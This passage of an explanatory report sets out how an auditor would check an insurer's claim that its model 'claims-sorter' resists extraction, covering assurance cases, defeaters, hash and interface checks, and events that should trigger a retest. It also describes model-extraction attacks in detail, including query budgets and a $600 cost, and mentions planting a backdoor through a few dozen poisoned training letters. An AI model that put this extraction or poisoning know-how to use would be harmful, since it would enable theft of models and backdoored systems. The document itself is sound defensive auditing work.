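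Testing more candidate parents helps, but it can also raise the chance of a false accusation. An auditor could compare claims-sorter's weights with those of ten popular open models and report that none appears to be an undeclared parent. But if the auditor ran ten independent tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, there would be about a 40% chance of falsely accusing an honest insurer at least once.

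Newer work lets an owner detect more kinds of omission. If a developer uses a teacher only to score a student's attempts, none of the teacher's text enters the training data, so a text watermark can't reveal that the teacher was used. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts a mark in the scores instead. The mark appeared in the form of students' answers and in how they solved problems. It remained detectable after further training, though deliberate removal weakened it. The method works only if the teacher's owner marked the scores beforehand.

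Proof of training data comes closest to testing completeness, because it checks whether the listed data accounts for the weights. But it misses small additions, and a few dozen poisoned letters could be enough to plant a backdoor. An auditor worried about such additions needs evidence from the training run itself, such as a signed record from an isolated job that had no access to other data. The insurer would have to set that up before the next retraining, since it can't be added to a finished run.

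## Building a security claim from test results and registry records

The insurer now has test reports, call logs, signed records and lineage checks. A customer who asks whether outsiders can copy claims-sorter won't read them all. The insurer has to state one claim and show how each piece of evidence supports it, so that anyone who doubts the claim can look for weaknesses in the argument.

### Assurance cases

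Engineers call this structure an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. It entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulators elsewhere mostly gave companies design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow the rules without thinking through what might go wrong. With a safety case, the company has to argue that its system is safe enough, and the reviewer assumes the system is not safe enough until the argument is convincing.

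Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. People tend to leave out the arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough. An insurer would make the same mistake if it attached a test report to the sentence "outsiders cannot copy claims-sorter". The insurer would still have to explain to customers why one tester's failure to copy the model is evidence of what a determined rival could do.

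Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Most of this work concerns models' dangerous abilities, not the copying of models. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. The difference matters partly because an attacker, unlike a worn bolt, may respond to an inspection by looking for another weakness.

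### A resistance claim for claims-sorter

Suppose that in August the insurer retrains claims-sorter from letter-base on corrected letters and registers the result as version 3. It also stops outside users from seeing log-probabilities. Before commissioning a new extraction test, it writes a document specifying the attacker, the measure and a maximum recovered share of 85%, and logs the document's hash.

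A sales team might summarise the result as "Independent experts tested claims-sorter and found it resistant to model extraction." The table compares that sentence with the full claim.

| Part | Full claim | What an auditor could not check from the sales team's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 3; weights with SHA-256 hash 94be…07d1 | Whether the experts tested the model now in service |
| Interface profile | Hash 5c12…e83a: urgency label only, one letter per call, 2,000 calls a day per account | Whether customers can see more than the testers could |
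| Query budget | 60,000 calls | Whether the testers gave up after a hundred |
| Data budget | 60,000 distinct letters, as many as the insurer's own archive supplied | Whether the testers had enough realistic letters |
| Attacker | Knows the parent model; trains two students from different families | Whether the student was too weak to learn |
| Metric | Recovered share on 2,000 unseen letters, spread evenly across the labels | What "resistant" measures |
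| Result | 78% for the best copy, with a margin of error of about 5 points; agreement 86% | Whether the experts found much or little |
| Dates | Limit logged on 4 September; test from 7 to 18 September | Whether the insurer chose its limit after seeing the result |
| Lapse | On any retest event, and on 31 March at the latest | Whether the claim still holds |

The share comes from a teacher that got 94% of the letters right and a student that got 54% right before training and 85.2% afterwards. Even the top of the margin, 83%, is below the limit. The insurer can therefore claim that none of the attackers it tested recovered more than 85%, but not that no attacker could.

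At one cent a call, a rival could buy the answers needed for such a copy for $600, so a customer who reads this claim may reasonably decide that claims-sorter hardly resists copying. The sales team's sentence describes the same test but leaves out the information the customer would need to reach that conclusion.

The claim also needs a defined scope. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies on the security of language models sold as online services. They concluded that an assurance claim must state which parts of the service it covers, because a guarantee for one part can fail when that part is combined with another. For example, the timing of a shared cache can reveal customers' prompts even if the model itself does not leak them. The insurer's claim covers copying through the customer interface, not theft of the weight file.

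### Looking for the objection that breaks the claim

The argument holds only if the insurer serves the model it tested, the assumed attacker is at least as capable as a realistic rival, and the measurement is accurate. Assurance specialists use the word "defeater" for an objection that would invalidate one of these conditions. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters systematically and recording both the objections and the answers, because people who build a case tend to read the evidence in its favour. It also describes a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. The insurer could ask a separate team to argue that a rival can copy claims-sorter almost perfectly.

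Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for these records, and report that using it exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies. A card for claims-sorter might record the objection that a rival could use a language model to write variations on its own letters, and so have far more than 60,000 distinct prompts. The insurer could answer by repeating the test with 60,000 extra synthetic letters. If the recovered share rose to 90%, the objection would stand and the insurer would have to withdraw or restrict the claim.

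Several pieces of evidence can also share one fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, warns against combining evidence without considering common causes of failure. If the hashes in the test report and the deployment record both came from the same registry field, they would match even if that field was wrong.

### What the auditor does

The auditor therefore computes the hash from the file that the live server has loaded and compares it with 94be…07d1. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) similarly call for companies to compare model hashes at least once a year and each time a model changes hands, and to verify signatures whenever they load a model from storage.

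Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study that compared samples of answers from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models with samples from the weights Meta had released. The answers differed statistically on 11 of 31 endpoints (addresses where a program can reach a model). The method detected a range of deliberate distortions with a median success rate of 77%, so it would miss some altered models. It also requires the original weights, which an ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't have.

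Next, the auditor compares the live interface with the tested profile, using an ordinary customer account and, if possible, an old one. The auditor can send the same letter twice, ask for log-probabilities, read every returned field and try a 2,001st call in one day. The auditor also checks the configuration history, because someone could have exposed log-probabilities in October and hidden them again before the audit.

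Repeating the whole extraction test would cost $600 in calls, so the auditor of claims-sorter could simply do it. For a large model, a sample has to suffice:

- Resend 1,000 of the tester's prompts and compare the answers with the saved ones.
- Score the tester's best student on new items that the company has never seen.
- Train one new student on a sixth of the saved answers, and compare it with the tester's own result at that budget.

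Two honest results that each have a margin of 5 points can differ by about 7 points by chance alone. A share of 74% would therefore not be a concern, but 92% would defeat the claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should choose their own measures and work where the company can't watch, so that it can't prepare for the test.

To check provenance, the auditor picks one dataset and follows it back to its source. Recomputing the hash of the raw letters shows only that nobody has changed the file since the insurer registered it, so the auditor also has to compare letters and labels with the claims archive. If somebody had altered 400 of 60,000 labels during the export, a random sample of 50 letters would have only a 28% chance of including an altered label. A sample of about 450 would have a 95% chance. A program that compares every letter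 would be better, although neither method would reveal labels changed in the archive itself.

The registry can't show which models are missing from it. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to compare the inventory with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems, and cloud bills can reveal a forgotten server. Suppose the registry lists version 1 as retired, but the auditor finds that an engineer left it running for a partner firm with log-probabilities visible. The claim about version 3 may still be true, but someone trying to copy the model would go to version 1.

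All these steps depend partly on what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues grade audits from level 1, which they consider the best current practice, to level 4, where the auditor could rule out significant deception. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

### Events that call for a new test

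An audit conclusion can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues want it to lapse automatically once an assumption behind it no longer holds. The insurer could therefore list the following events in its claim as ones that would make it lapse.

| Event | How the insurer finds out | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a compressed copy | The loading software finds a new hash | Full test |
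| New output field, such as a confidence score | Software compares the live profile with the tested one | Full test that uses the new field |
| Higher rate limit or lower price | The same comparison | Test with a larger query budget |
| Stronger student model within attackers' reach | A named employee reviews new models every quarter | Train the new student on the saved answers |
| Newly published attack | The same employee reviews new research | Try it on the saved answers, or make new calls if it needs them |
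| More outside calls than the query budget | Call logs | Test with a larger query budget |

At the limit of 2,000 calls a day, one account needs 30 days to make 60,000 calls. If the insurer raised the limit to 20,000, those calls would take three days, and there would be less reason to expect an attacker to stop at 60,000.

A company is most likely to overlook a stronger student or a new attack, because neither changes anything in its own systems. The claim therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of events. In these cases, a tester who kept the answers may be able to retest without new calls by training another student on them.

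Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If a company retrains its model every night, a strict rule that ends a claim whenever the weights change would end every claim within a day. The company could instead run a small extraction test each night and a full one each quarter, and announce beforehand how far the nightly result may move before the claim lapses.

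### Could the records help an attacker?

A leaked registry could make copying easier. It names the parent model, which can help an attacker recover fine-tuned layers, and the extraction report describes the attacks that worked best.

Keeping the parent model secret often gives less protection than it seems to. Zhou and colleagues describe a tool called LLMmap that distinguished 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy after only eight exchanges. But LLMmap needs text answers, and claims-sorter returns only a label, so secrecy does give the insurer some protection.

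The insurer can show the claim to customers and the evidence only to the auditor. Any customer can already see most of the interface profile, and a hash reveals nothing useful about the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read sensitive records on the company's premises or in a "clean room", an isolated environment that companies already use to examine each other's books before a merger. An auditor can also check a random sample of lineage records without copying the whole registry. More automated arrangements are at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in live service.

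Even the short claim carries some risk, because a rival could learn from it that $600 of calls is enough for a fairly good copy. The insurer might reasonably share that figure only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Having no records would be worse, because the insurer couldn't tell which model it had tested or which deployed models were trained on poisoned data.

### Could paperwork replace security?

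Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that exist only to approve a decision already made. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of the confirmation bias that can follow when people focus only on proving a claim. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

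Companies could easily repeat this problem in AI audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep it by signing a contract with an auditor.

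The best protection is a security claim that a test can disprove. The insurer logged its limit before the test, so an auditor can prove the claim wrong by training a better student. A policy document promising "appropriate measures against extraction" can't be tested this way. The auditor must also be free to report a failure. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, and they note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

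Outside evaluators find faults in AI systems, but the companies' public response is often weak. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports on leading models and counted 211 adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked a specific and proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these faults without announcing it. The study covers safety evaluations in general, so it doesn't show how often an audit of extraction tests or registry records would find something wrong.

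It does give a customer good reason to ask what happened after an audit. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors confirm that a company retested its model after a fix. If the auditor finds version 1 still running for the partner firm, the insurer should shut it down, record the date and let the auditor try to reach it again.
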